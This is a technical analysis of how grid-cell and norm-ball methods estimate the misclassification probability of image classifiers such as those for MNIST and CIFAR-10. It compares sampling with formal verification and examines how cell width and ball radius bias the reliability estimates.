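For MNIST, a single interval per pixel is too wide, because its width of 1 exceeds the measured minimum distance of 0.737. Two intervals are enough, which gives 2<sup>784</sup> cells, or about 10<sup>236</sup>. Each cell contains all the grey images that round to the same black-and-white picture. CIFAR-10 needs a width below 0.212, so each of its 3,072 values needs five intervals.

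| Data | Input values | Cell width | Number of cells | Factor from halving the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional running example | 2 | 0.004 | 62,500 | 4 |
| CORONET, ten intervals per input | 11 | 0.1 | 10<sup>11</sup> | 2,048 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.5 | about 10<sup>236</sup> | about 10<sup>236</sup> |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.2 | about 10<sup>2147</sup> | about 10<sup>925</sup> |

Zhao and colleagues expect faster and more parallel computers to ease the time constraint. That is reasonable for millions of cells, but a computer a billion times faster would only lower the exponent for MNIST from 236 to 227. They also point out that compressing the images does not reduce the number of cells, because the classifier must still be robust to changes in pixels, so the cells to be tested are still in pixel space.

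### Testing a sample of balls

For images, the analyst tests as many norm balls as the available computing time allows. Dong and colleagues used 70,000 balls for MNIST and 25,000 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST balls take 0.43 seconds each, or about 8 hours. The CIFAR-10 balls take 6.74 seconds each, or about 47 hours, on a machine with an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. The CIFAR-10 network has 15 million parameters, compared with 200,000 for the MNIST network. Each ball is a separate calculation, so a hundred such machines could finish CIFAR-10 in about half an hour.

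These times would be much longer with simple random sampling, which needs about 10<sup>19</sup> points to find an error that occurs once in 10<sup>19</sup>. The image experiments use adaptive multilevel splitting instead. This method draws points in the ball, keeps the 10% closest to being misclassified, and generates new points at least as close. Each round reaches a region about a tenth as probable as the last, so 19 rounds are enough. In his guide, Zhao lists faster variants, including one that uses the network's gradients to steer the sampling, but notes that there is no common benchmark for comparing them.

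Unlike the grid method, this method takes no longer when the radius shrinks. The number of balls stays the same, but they cover less of the space because halving the radius divides each ball's volume by 2<sup>d</sup>. Together, the 25,000 CIFAR-10 balls cover at most about 10<sup>−2143</sup> of pixel space.

Almost all of pixel space is meaningless noise, so whether future inputs fall inside a ball matters more than how much of the space the balls cover. Few future inputs will, because an image is typically about five times the ball radius from its nearest neighbour in CIFAR-10 and three times in MNIST.

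Even with poor coverage, balls around a random sample of future inputs would give an unbiased estimate of the error rate on such inputs with noise added. But the 70,000 images are the entire MNIST collection, and the classifier was trained on 60,000 of them. It mislabels 0.5% of its training images and 2.35% of the test images, so balls around training images probably make it look too reliable.

The results for MNIST also depend heavily on the shortcut. Dong and colleagues estimate a pmi of 0.000474 from their 70,000 balls, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.0365 from cells in the compressed space. The estimates differ by a factor of 77, although the networks have identical training and test errors. The lower estimate is hard to reconcile with the classifier's published error rates, which imply that it mislabels about 540 of the 70,000 images, or 0.8%, without added noise. The autoencoder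 may turn some of those images into cleaner digits that the classifier labels correctly, or the estimated profile may give them very little weight. In either case, the estimate omits most of the errors that an ordinary test would find.

Zhao and colleagues suggest another way to limit the work, which does account for the whole space. The analyst tests the most probable cells first, stops when the tested cells hold, say, 99% of the probability, and assigns the rest an error rate of 1. This gives a cautious estimate, but the untested 1% alone adds 0.01 to the pmi. To support a claim of one error in 100,000, the tested cells would have to hold more than 99.999% of the probability. The analyst could instead assign the untested cells the average error rate of the tested ones, but that assumes the classifier does as well on rare inputs as on common ones.

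### Why larger balls are harder to verify

To prove that a ball contains no errors, a verifier subtracts the network's score for each other class from its score for the correct class and looks for the lowest value each difference can reach in the ball. If all these lowest values are above zero, the network labels every point in the ball correctly.

A larger ball makes this search harder. Most of these networks use neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose a neuron receives the difference between two pixel values, 0.6 and 0.5. In a ball of radius 0.04, the difference stays between 0.02 and 0.18, so the neuron always passes it on unchanged and the verifier can treat the neuron as a linear function. In a ball of radius 0.1, the difference ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so the verifier has to consider both cases. Each such neuron can double the number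 of cases, so 20 of them can produce about a million.

De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the worst-case running time of verification is exponential in the size of the network. Verifiers save time by calculating outer limits on the network's scores, which can settle many cases at once. These limits become looser as the ball grows, and loose limits may include a wrong answer that the network never gives.

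Dong and colleagues tried a verifier of this kind, AI2, on one ball for each of four networks. The table compares its results with the error rate they estimated by sampling and the smallest error-causing change found by the DeepFool attack.

| Network | Ball radius | Sampled error rate | Smallest change found by DeepFool | AI2 guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 0.315 | None |
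| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> | 0.791 | None |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.019 | None |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1 | 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> | 0.215 | None |

AI2 failed on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network because the network misclassifies 42% of the points in the ball. In the other three balls, errors are either extremely rare or absent. DeepFool found none, but it does not always find the smallest change that causes an error. AI2's bounds may have been too loose to verify these balls. Whether errors are extremely rare or absent hardly matters for a reliability estimate, because an error rate of 10<sup>−19</sup> is effectively zero. Dong and colleagues did not run AI2 on the full set of balls because it would have taken too much computation.

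Other researchers have measured how the size of the ball affects verification. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) found that the same network takes longer to verify at a larger radius, and that networks trained to withstand larger changes are faster to verify. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a verifier that considers all inputs on which a network has at least a chosen confidence level. On one benchmark, it proved robustness at radius 0.001 for every confidence level of 60% or above. At radius 0.01, it ran out of time or memory for every level of 80% or below.

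A similar pattern appears when the limit is on the number of altered pixels instead of the size of the change. The verifier in *FocusBranch* (2026) succeeded in 99.8% of cases with three altered pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five.

However, some of the decline at larger radii comes from real errors. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that verified accuracy on 200 CIFAR-10 images fell from 50% at radius 1/255 to 39.5% at 2/255. Accuracy under attack at 2/255 was also 39.5%, so the verifier had certified every image that the model still classified correctly under attack, and a better verifier could not have raised the figure.

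### Radii that verifiers reach in 2026

The largest radii come from networks trained to be easy to verify. Ordinary adversarial training uses the worst change an attack can find. Certified training also penalises the network when the calculated limits on its scores allow a wrong answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the following results for its version of certified training. Certified accuracy counts only the test images with a proof.

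| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Ball radius in the reliability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 0.300 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 0.300 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 (0.008) | 79.21% | 65.08% | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 53.69% | 35.84% | 0.100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 (0.004) | 40.06% | 28.19% | Not used |

At 8/255, a specialised architecture called SortNet does better, with a certified accuracy of 40.39%. De Palma reaches a certified accuracy of 14.12% at 1/255 on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

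On MNIST, verification now works at the reliability model's full radius of 0.3, but the proofs are less useful because the correct label of some digits changes within that radius. On CIFAR-10, the largest radius in the table is less than a third of the model's 0.100, and certified accuracy there is only 36%. The Tiny ImageNet radius is about 1/34 of the r measured for that dataset.

These results do not carry over to other networks. De Palma tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that kept the correct label on 73% of images under attack at radius 2/255. The verifier, with up to 600 seconds per image, could verify only 1.2% of the first 500. Similarly, Melis and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network that was 98.97% accurate under attack at radius 0.1, but their verifier could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. An assessor usually receives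 a finished classifier, so verification is practical only if the developer planned for it. For CIFAR-10, the developer would have had to accept a large loss of ordinary accuracy.

The annual competition for verifiers uses similarly small radii for photographs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a CIFAR-10 test with two deliberately small vision transformers, a radius of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per image. The test's designers removed images that a simple method could already verify, so it represents the harder cases. Verification can take days even when the input is small. For a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs and 300 neurons each, checking a property originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

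Even where verification succeeds, it takes much longer than sampling. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, averaged about 120 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in the tests at 1/255 and 2/255. At that speed, verifying 25,000 balls would take 35 days, compared with 47 hours for sampling balls with a radius at least twelve times as large. This comparison is rough because the networks and computers differ.

A proof for part of a cell does not help much either. For cells larger than the region a verifier can prove, Dong and colleagues suggest a cautious rule that sets the error rate equal to the proven share of the cell. Zhao and colleagues also use that share, but a cautious estimate has to use the unproven share. In two dimensions, a proof that reaches 99% of the cell radius leaves only 2% of the cell unproven. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the same proof covers 0.99<sup>3072</sup> of the cell, or about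 4 parts in 100 trillion, so a cautious estimate counts practically the whole cell as errors. Covering the cell with smaller proven balls brings back the original problem, since it takes 13<sup>3072</sup> balls of radius 2/255, 13 to a side.

### Cells without a labelled example

The running example has 4,674 data points, so at least 57,826 of its 62,500 cells are empty. If n points are evenly spread over the square, a cell of width w contains nw<sup>2</sup> of them on average, and the share of empty cells is about e<sup>−nw²</sup>. The table applies this formula to several widths.

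| Cell width | Number of cells | Time at 0.04 seconds per cell | Data points per cell | Empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 15,625 | 10 minutes | 0.30 | 74% |
| 0.004 | 62,500 | 42 minutes | 0.075 | 93% |
| 0.002 | 250,000 | 2.8 hours | 0.019 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 11 hours | 0.005 | 99.5% |

Real data are less evenly spread, which leaves even more cells empty. To keep the same number of points per cell after halving the cell width, the analyst needs 2<sup>d</sup> times as much data. That is four times as much in two dimensions and about 10<sup>925</sup> times as much for CIFAR-10, which no image collection could provide. Dong and colleagues expect most empty image cells to stay empty forever.

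The classifier's own predictions decide the label of every empty cell by vote, so smaller cells make the estimate depend more on the classifier and less on the data. As the cells shrink, the classifier predicts a single label throughout nearly every empty cell. The vote adopts that label even if it is wrong, so the error isn't counted. With enough very small cells, the estimated pmi would approach zero for almost any classifier, even a bad one. Human labels would prevent this, but the running example already has more than twelve times as many empty cells as labelled points.

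Using balls for images avoids the vote, but most balls contain no second image that could reveal a wrong label. The grid has the same problem when its cells are small, because labels can conflict only in a cell with at least two data points. If the data were spread evenly, only about 170 of the 62,500 cells in the running example would have two or more.

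## What goes wrong when cells are too large

Large cells hold more data than small ones, but they are more likely to contain inputs of two classes, in which case no single label is correct for the whole cell. How much this distorts the reliability estimate depends on the rules for labelling cells.

### How each type of cell gets its label

Dong and colleagues sort grid cells into three types according to the data points they contain.

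The data points in a normal cell all have the same label, and the whole cell takes that label, even if it contains only one point. If that point lies near a border between classes, the label may be wrong for most of the cell.

An empty cell contains no data points and gets its label from a vote of the classifier's own predictions. Dong and colleagues justify this by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. This is enough with two classes, because the correct label wins the vote if the classifier is right more than half the time and enough random points are used, but it can fail with ten. A ten-class classifier that is right 15% of the time beats random guessing, but if it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer wins the vote.

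The voting theorem in Zhang and Sun's *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) does not justify the rule for empty cells. It applies to classifiers that must be correct at an input and give the same answer in most of the surrounding ball. The best such classifier, they prove, always gives the most common answer among an input's neighbours. But the votes are the classifier's own predictions, and the theorem does not show that the winning answer is correct. Zhang and Sun also tested voting among 100 random neighbours on four datasets, with three training methods. Voting raised the share of inputs that met both conditions in all 12 cases, by up to 5.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10. They could check correctness only because the test inputs had labels, which an empty cell lacks.

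A cross-boundary cell contains data points with different labels, and the model counts it as entirely wrong. This is deliberately cautious, and Dong and colleagues expect such cells to be very rare if the estimate of r is accurate.

### Why the cautious rule rarely applies

In the two-dimensional running example, the rule for cross-boundary cells can never apply. The cells are 0.004 wide, and red and green points in the dataset are at least 0.004013 apart, so no cell can contain both colours. The analyst would find no cross-boundary cells wherever the true border ran, because the same dataset sets the cell width and supplies the points for the check.

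New data could reveal some of the cells that the border crosses, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, but the data are too sparse to reveal many. Suppose the points are evenly spread and the border is a straight vertical line through 250 cells. A fresh sample of 4,674 points would put both colours in the same cell only about 0.2 times on average. A sample ten times as large would do so in about 16 of the 250 cells.

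Even one such discovery would matter for a demanding reliability claim. If all cells are equally probable, changing one cell's error rate from 0 to 1 raises the pmi by 1/62,500, or 0.000016, which is more than the 0.00001 allowed by a claim of one error in 100,000.

Zhao and colleagues recommend partitioning the space again when new data significantly change the estimate of r. The new cells would be narrower than the distance between the closest differently labelled points, so the cross-boundary cell and its penalty would disappear. That is reasonable if each smaller cell really does contain only one class. If the classes touch, the new grid has more cross-boundary cells than the old one, and the analyst has again removed the only ones that could be identified from the data.

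For images, each ball takes the label of the image at its centre, and at the chosen radius no ball contains a dataset image from another class. The cautious rule therefore has no effect for images either.

### How much of the grid lies on the border

Neither reliability paper calculates how much border cells could affect the pmi, but a simple case shows the scale. If a straight border runs between opposite sides of the unit square, the operational profile is flat, and the classifier places the border perfectly, the true pmi is zero.

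A vertical border passes through one cell in each of the 250 rows. A tilted border enters a new cell whenever it crosses a grid line. There are 249 inner grid lines in each direction, so a nearly diagonal border can pass through 1 + 249 + 249 = 499 cells. Border cells therefore make up 0.4% to 0.8% of the area.

If the analyst knew which cells these were and counted them all as wrong, the perfect classifier would get a pmi of 0.4% to 0.8%. Dong and colleagues report 0.49% for their real classifier. With a flat profile, however, their unweighted average of the cell error rates, 0.30%, is a fairer comparison. That average is below 0.4%, so if the true border has this form, the model cannot have counted every border cell as wrong.

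With majority labels, the perfect classifier is counted as wrong only on the smaller side of each cell that the class border crosses. If a vertical border is equally likely to fall anywhere within its column, the smaller side takes up a quarter of the cell on average. For a nearly diagonal border, the smaller sides add up to a third of a cell per row on average.

| Border | Cells crossed | Share of area | Recorded pmi with majority labels | Recorded pmi if all border cells count as wrong |
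|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 250 | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| Nearly diagonal | 499 | 0.80% | 0.13% | 0.80% |

Majority labels alone could thus produce between a third and a half of the 0.30% average, even if the classifier made no real errors. They can also hide errors, since a classifier that gives every input in a border cell that cell's majority label would get a perfect score while mislabeling 0.10% to 0.13% of inputs.

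The vote can hide much larger errors when the classifier puts the border in the wrong place. Suppose the classifier's border is vertical but 0.02 (five cell widths) too far to the right, so it mislabels 2% of inputs. About 93% of the cells in the mislabelled strip contain no data point, and in those the vote gives the wrong label and no errors are recorded. The other 7% contain a data point that reveals the error, and they contribute about 0.14% to the recorded pmi. The cells along the classifier's border add another 0.10%, which brings the recorded pmi to 0.24%, about an eighth of the true value. The classifier in the running example mislabels only 0.05% of its training points, which rules out a shift this large along the whole border, but it could still make smaller errors between those points.

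### What happens as the cells widen

The next table shows results for all three labelling rules, using a perfect classifier with a vertical border, a flat profile and 4,674 evenly spread data points. The true pmi is zero in every row, and the figures are averages over possible positions of the border and the points.

| Cell width | Grid | Share of area in border cells | Border cells whose data show both colours | Recorded pmi |
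|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 250 × 250 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 100 × 100 | 1% | 3% | 0.30% |
| 0.02 | 50 × 50 | 2% | 25% | 0.91% |
| 0.05 | 20 × 20 | 5% | 83% | 4.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 × 10 | 10% | 96% | 9.6% |

Making the cells 25 times as wide increases the recorded error nearly 100 times. Together, the border cells cover 25 times the area, and the penalty in each is almost four times as large because nearly all of them contain both colours and count as entirely wrong.

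This failure is less dangerous for a safety assessment because it makes a good classifier look bad, and the analyst can see why from the number of cross-boundary cells. With sparser data, the same wide cells would mostly get a single label, and the errors could go in either direction without warning.

Wide cells can also erase small features. If a red island 0.05 wide lies inside a green cell 0.2 wide, the majority label is green, and a classifier that correctly labels the island red scores worse than one that labels it green. Zhang and Sun show a similar effect on Chan, their synthetic dataset with abrupt changes between two classes. When they spread each class's probability over balls of radius 0.15, the more likely class in the middle of the dataset switched.

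These calculations assume that the classes touch. If there is a gap of width D between them, no cell narrower than D contains both. For a vertical gap and cells slightly wider than D, a column contains both colours only if the entire gap falls inside it, which has probability (w − D)/w. The smaller coloured part is then (w − D)/4 wide on average. With majority labels, the perfect classifier's recorded pmi is therefore

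$$\frac{(w-D)^2}{4w} \quad \text{for } w > D .$$

If D is 0.004 and the analyst uses cells 0.005 wide, the recorded error is only 0.005%, compared with 0.125% if the classes touch. Slightly overestimating D does little harm when there is a real gap. Assuming a gap where none exists is much worse, because the error then doesn't reach zero at any width.

### The tradeoff between border error and cost

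The two-dimensional result also holds for any number of input values, d, if the border is smooth and the cells are small compared with its curves.

1. The border is a surface with one dimension fewer than the space, so the number of cells it passes through is proportional to w<sup>−(d−1)</sup>.
2. Each cell has volume w<sup>d</sup>, so the border cells together fill a share of the space proportional to w.
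3. The labelling error is at most the probability in those cells, so it too shrinks in proportion to w. Majority labels and the cautious rule differ only in the constant.
4. The grid has w<sup>−d</sup> cells, and at a fixed time per cell the cost grows at the same rate.

Combining the last two steps gives

$$\text{border error} \propto w, \qquad \text{cost} \propto w^{-d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{border error} \propto \text{cost}^{-1/d} .$$

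Reducing the border error by a factor of ten therefore requires 100 times as many cells with two inputs and 100 billion times as many with 11.

A claim of one error in 100,000 in the two-dimensional example requires the border error alone to be below 0.00001. With majority labels and a vertical border, the cells must be 0.00004 wide. At 0.04 seconds each, the 625 million cells would take over nine months. If the analyst counts every border cell as wrong, the cells must be 0.00001 wide, and the calculation would take nearly 13 years.

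Most of that work would be wasted on cells far from the border, where a large cell gets the same label as a small one. *Improved Classification Rates under Refined Margin Conditions* (2016) uses this fact to analyse classifiers that label space cell by cell, and finds that approximating the border with cells causes no error in the region far from it. An analyst who repeatedly quartered only the border cells could reach a width below 0.00004 with about 100,000 cells. But the analyst would have to know where the correct border is, and usually knows only where the classifier puts it. For images, refining only the border cells would merely reduce the exponent in the number of cells from d to d − 1, or from 784 to 783 for MNIST.

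### Why the radius changes the answer for images

For a grid, the pmi has a true value that does not depend on the cells, and smaller cells with correct labels give a closer estimate of it. The ball method used for images does not guarantee this. A larger radius adds more noise to the images, so results at different radii measure different properties of the classifier.

Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, developed the sampling method that both reliability papers use inside each ball. The method estimates the proportion of inputs that violate a chosen property, under a probability distribution the user supplies. In the reliability model, this distribution is uniform over the ball, so changing the radius changes the quantity the analyst is estimating.

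A ball of radius zero contains only its centre, so its error rate is 1 if the classifier mislabels the centre and 0 otherwise. The estimated pmi is then the ordinary error rate on the centres, weighted by the operational profile. If the centres are test images, this is a weighted test error. Dong and colleagues use reconstructed images, most of them from the training set, so their estimate would approach the weighted error on those reconstructions as the radius shrinks.

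That limit depends on measuring errors against the correct label. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes Webb and colleagues' measure as the probability that a random point in the ball gets a different prediction from the centre. Under that definition, every classifier has zero error at radius zero, however inaccurate it is. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random changes, likewise describes this robustness as the probability that the prediction stays the same. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses both conventions. It defines an adversarial example by comparison with the correct label but interprets robustness as an unchanged prediction. If a classifier mislabels an image in the same way throughout the ball, its error rate there is 100% when measured against the correct label and 0% when measured against the prediction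 at the centre. An assessor who takes a robustness figure from another study needs to know which convention that study used.

At the other extreme, a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. If the analyst discards pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, every ball contains the same images, but the label they inherit depends on the ball's class. With ten equally common classes, any answer the classifier gives for an image is wrong for nine of the ten labels, so the estimated pmi is 90% for every classifier.

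The estimate can change a lot across the radii that r-separation allows. Siedel and colleagues' noise tests on CIFAR-10 approximate the ball method with a flat profile and test images as the centres. For their ordinarily trained network, the error rate rose from about 8% without noise to about 40% at the measured r. Any smaller radius also satisfies the rule, so an analyst could report any error rate between those two.

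*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) reports the same trend on CIFAR-10, using a conservative estimator for cases in which the noise distribution is unknown. The estimator's robustness scores for the network ResNet18 fell steadily as the evaluation radius increased. The scores also depended on the radius used to train the estimator. At an evaluation radius of 32/255 (0.125), the score was 59.79 with an estimator trained at 4/255 and 52.49 with one trained at 16/255.

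The estimate does not have to rise with every increase in radius, however. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) notes that worst-case robust error equals ordinary error at radius zero and is never below it, but the proportion of a ball that is mislabelled can fall below ordinary error. Suppose the classifier mislabels an MNIST image and everything within 0.01 of it, but nothing farther away. The ball's error rate is 1 up to a radius of 0.01. At 0.02, the mislabelled region fills only 2<sup>−784</sup> of the ball, so the estimate is almost zero even though the classifier still gets the original image wrong. Real mislabelled regions are not this regular, but the example shows how adding noise can make a classifier look more reliable than its test error indicates.

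### What the estimate measures at a large radius

A low pmi at a large radius mainly shows that a classifier tolerates random noise, and gives little assurance about particular changes of the same size. Dong and colleagues used the DeepFool attack to search for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, and the results differ sharply from the sampled estimates.

| Network | Ball radius | Average smallest error-causing change found | Estimated pmi |
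|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 0.198 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 0.514 | 0.000177 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1 | 0.337 | 0.0968 |

For the ordinary MNIST network, the average change needed to cause an error is well inside the ball, yet random sampling gives an error rate of less than one in 2,000. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) summarises theory that helps to explain this. Measured in Euclidean distance, a classifier can tolerate more random noise than worst-case change, and the ratio between the two grows with the square root of the number of input values. That square root is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10.

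Zhang and Sun quantify how weak the worst-case assurance becomes. Suppose the best possible classifier gives a different answer in at most a share κ of a ball of radius ε. Their result guarantees that its answer stays the same within

$$\varepsilon\left(1-(2\kappa)^{1/d}\right)$$

of the centre. If κ is 10%, this is 55% of the radius in two dimensions but only 0.05% for CIFAR-10. In a ball of radius 0.1, the guaranteed region has a radius of about 0.00005, far less than one brightness level.

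The choice of radius can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. On unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, Dong and colleagues' ordinary network has an error rate of 8.5% and their adversarially trained network 16.3%. With balls of radius 0.1, the adversarially trained network looks more than three times as reliable. An assessor using very small balls around test images would therefore choose the ordinary network, while one using the published radius would choose the adversarially trained one. This conflict can matter in practice. For a ground robot that recognises traffic signs, adversarial training lowered the average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large drop can harm reliability.

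The inherited labels also become less trustworthy as the radius grows. People read about a fifth of MNIST digits differently after deliberate changes of up to 0.3, and Zhang and Sun's calculated ceiling on robust accuracy falls steadily as the radius increases on all four of their datasets. Random noise changes labels far less often than a deliberate search does, so the ceiling cannot be applied directly to the pmi. But without human labels, an analyst who sees the pmi rise with the radius cannot tell how much of the increase comes from classifier errors and how much from wrong labels.

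### The CORONET experiment

Dong and colleagues varied the radius in one case study, on the CORONET tool for cancer patients with COVID-19. CORONET is a decision tree that applies a series of threshold tests to its inputs to reach one of three outputs. The estimated reliability fell as the radius rose, which Dong and colleagues say matches intuition because larger disturbances cause more uncertainty.

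The size of the disturbances in the test changed, but the classifier stayed the same, and nothing suggests that its patients changed. Its true pmi therefore cannot depend on the radius, so the estimates cannot all be correct.

The structure of a decision tree could explain the decline, because the tree's output changes only when an input crosses a threshold. If a patient's values are 0.05 from the nearest threshold, a ball of radius 0.04 contains no change of output, but a ball of radius 0.10 may contain many. The reliability model counts each change as an error. Yet a patient on the other side of the threshold may be more severely ill, in which case the tree's different output is correct.

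Dong and colleagues also compared their method with 100,000 simple random samples and got equivalent estimates. They add that their method finds rare errors more easily when the radius is tiny, which suggests that both methods sampled the same disturbances. If so, the agreement shows that the sampling works, but it does not support any particular radius, because both methods would share any wrong labels. The pmi could be checked against independent outcomes for new patients.

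### Two estimates for MNIST

The two reliability papers' estimates for ordinarily trained MNIST networks differ by a factor of 77. This difference cannot safely be attributed to the radius. The printed radii, 0.100 and 0.300, are not directly comparable because the 0.100 is a distance in the autoencoder's compressed space, and several other parts of the method changed as well.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
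|---|---|---|
| MNIST pmi | 0.0365 | 0.000474 |
| CIFAR-10 pmi | 0.2344 | 0.3152 |
| MNIST test error | 0.0235 | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR-10 test error | 0.0853 | 0.0854 |
| Centres of the balls | Many points from each cell of the compressed space | Reconstructions of the collected images |
| Selection | The most probable cells | A random sample of balls |
| Source of the label | The cell in the compressed space | The original image |
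| Ball radius in pixel space | Not stated | 0.300 for MNIST, 0.100 for CIFAR-10 |

Both groups say they based the pixel radius on the r-separation distance, so the radius may have been similar in the two studies. The network is also an unlikely explanation, because the MNIST training and test errors are identical.

The change in the centres seems more likely to matter. A point chosen from a cell of the compressed space may not match any collected image, and the autoencoder may turn it into a blurred shape between two digits. If the cell's label does not fit that shape, the analyst records errors throughout the ball. A reconstruction of a real digit is usually cleaner, and its label comes from a person who saw the original. This would explain the lower MNIST estimate in the later paper, but not why the CIFAR-10 estimate rose by a third.

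The two estimates move in opposite directions, so a change that always raises or always lowers the pmi cannot explain both. To isolate the effect of the radius, an analyst would have to vary it while keeping the network, centres, labels and weights fixed. Neither paper reports such a test for images.

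## Methods for setting the radius

Zhao et al. and Dong et al. choose one radius for a whole dataset, based on the distance between its two closest inputs with different labels. An analyst can also let the radius vary between inputs, set the closest pairs aside, or test graded changes, such as blur, rather than noise within a fixed distance.

### The published rule

Neither reliability paper writes the rule out as a procedure, but it comes to five steps.

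1. Clean the data by removing images with conflicting labels, such as the duplicates in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, and images that show more than one labelled object.
2. Compute the minimum inter-class distance, D, over all pairs with different labels.
3. Choose a cell width just below D or, for norm balls, a radius just below D/2.
4. Divide the input space into cells of that width, or place a ball around each image.
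5. Recompute D as labelled data arrive, and repeat the partition if D has changed significantly.

The table lists the published choices. In the two-dimensional rows, both figures refer to the full cell width.

| Data | Published r | Chosen radius | Margin below r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional running example | 0.004013 | 0.004 | 0.3% |
| Sparse synthetic points | 0.004392 | 0.004 | 9% |
| Dense synthetic points | 0.002001 | 0.002 | 0.05% |
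| MNIST, compressed space | 0.1003 | 0.100 | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, compressed space | 0.1947 | 0.125 | 36% |
| MNIST, pixels | 0.369 | 0.300 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.106 | 0.100 | 6% |
| Underwater robot, pixels | Not stated | 0.06 | Unknown |

The rows for compressed space come from Zhao and colleagues, and the pixel rows come from Dong and colleagues. Neither paper explains its margins, but they look like the result of rounding, since widths of 0.004 and 0.002 divide the unit square into exactly 250 and 500 columns.

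A margin of 0.3% gives almost no protection against new data. If the classes in the running example touch, the number of close pairs grows with the cube of the distance, so a new pair closer than 0.004013 has only about a 1% chance of being more than 0.004 apart. The other 99% of the time, the cells are wider than the new minimum.

The same scaling gives a way to choose a margin. If a dataset grows g-fold and the classes touch, the expected number of differently labelled pairs closer than the cell width w is roughly

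$$g^2\left(\frac{w}{D}\right)^{d+1},$$

where D is the minimum measured today and d is the number of independent ways the inputs vary. Suppose the analyst expects ten times as much data and wants this number to be no more than 0.05. With d = 16 for CIFAR-10, as before, the width has to be 36% below D, which gives a ball radius of 0.068 instead of 0.100. For the running example, the width has to fall to 0.00032. The grid would then have nearly 10 million cells and take over four and a half days at 0.04 seconds per cell. The formula is only a rough guide, and a real gap between the classes would allow a smaller margin.

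For the underwater robot, Dong and colleagues mention that the analyst could keep images that show several objects and label each by its dominant object, either the one with the largest outline or the one with the highest priority. This retains scenes that the robot will meet, but it can violate r-separation. If a pipe and a gas tank take up almost equal areas, a slight camera movement changes which is larger, and two nearly identical images get different labels. Ranking objects by priority avoids this problem, but the label can still change abruptly when a high-priority object enters the edge of the picture.

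### A separate radius for each example

When all examples share a single radius, the closest pair of differently labelled examples limits it, even for examples far from any other class. Each example can instead have its own radius, just under half the distance to its nearest differently labelled neighbour. Balls of different classes still cannot overlap, because the distance between two differently labelled examples is at least as large as either one's nearest-neighbour distance. It is therefore at least the average of those two distances, which is greater than the sum of the two radii.

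The table applies both rules to six made-up images with two pixels each. The radii are upper limits.

| Example | Pixel values | Distance to nearest example of other colour | Radius under the global rule | Radius under the per-example rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | (0.10, 0.20) | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Red 2 | (0.20, 0.70) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Red 3 | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
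| Green 1 | (0.46, 0.52) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Green 2 | (0.80, 0.30) | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Green 3 | (0.90, 0.90) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The closest two examples from different classes are Red 3 and Green 1, so D is the distance between them, 0.06. Under the global rule, a grid needs cells narrower than D, and a width of 0.05 gives 400 cells. Balls of the global radius cover about 2% of the square, compared with about 46% when each example has its own radius. Computing the separate radii takes little extra work, because the search for D already finds each example's nearest neighbour of another class.

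*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) gives each input its own region, containing all the points closer to it than to any input of another class. A ball with a radius of half the nearest-neighbour distance always fits inside this region. The paper proves that a classifier can keep the correct label throughout these regions without losing accuracy. Some equally accurate classifiers are more robust in certain places, but none is more robust everywhere. In the made-up dataset, Red 3 could have a radius of 0.04 only if Green 1's radius shrank to 0.02.

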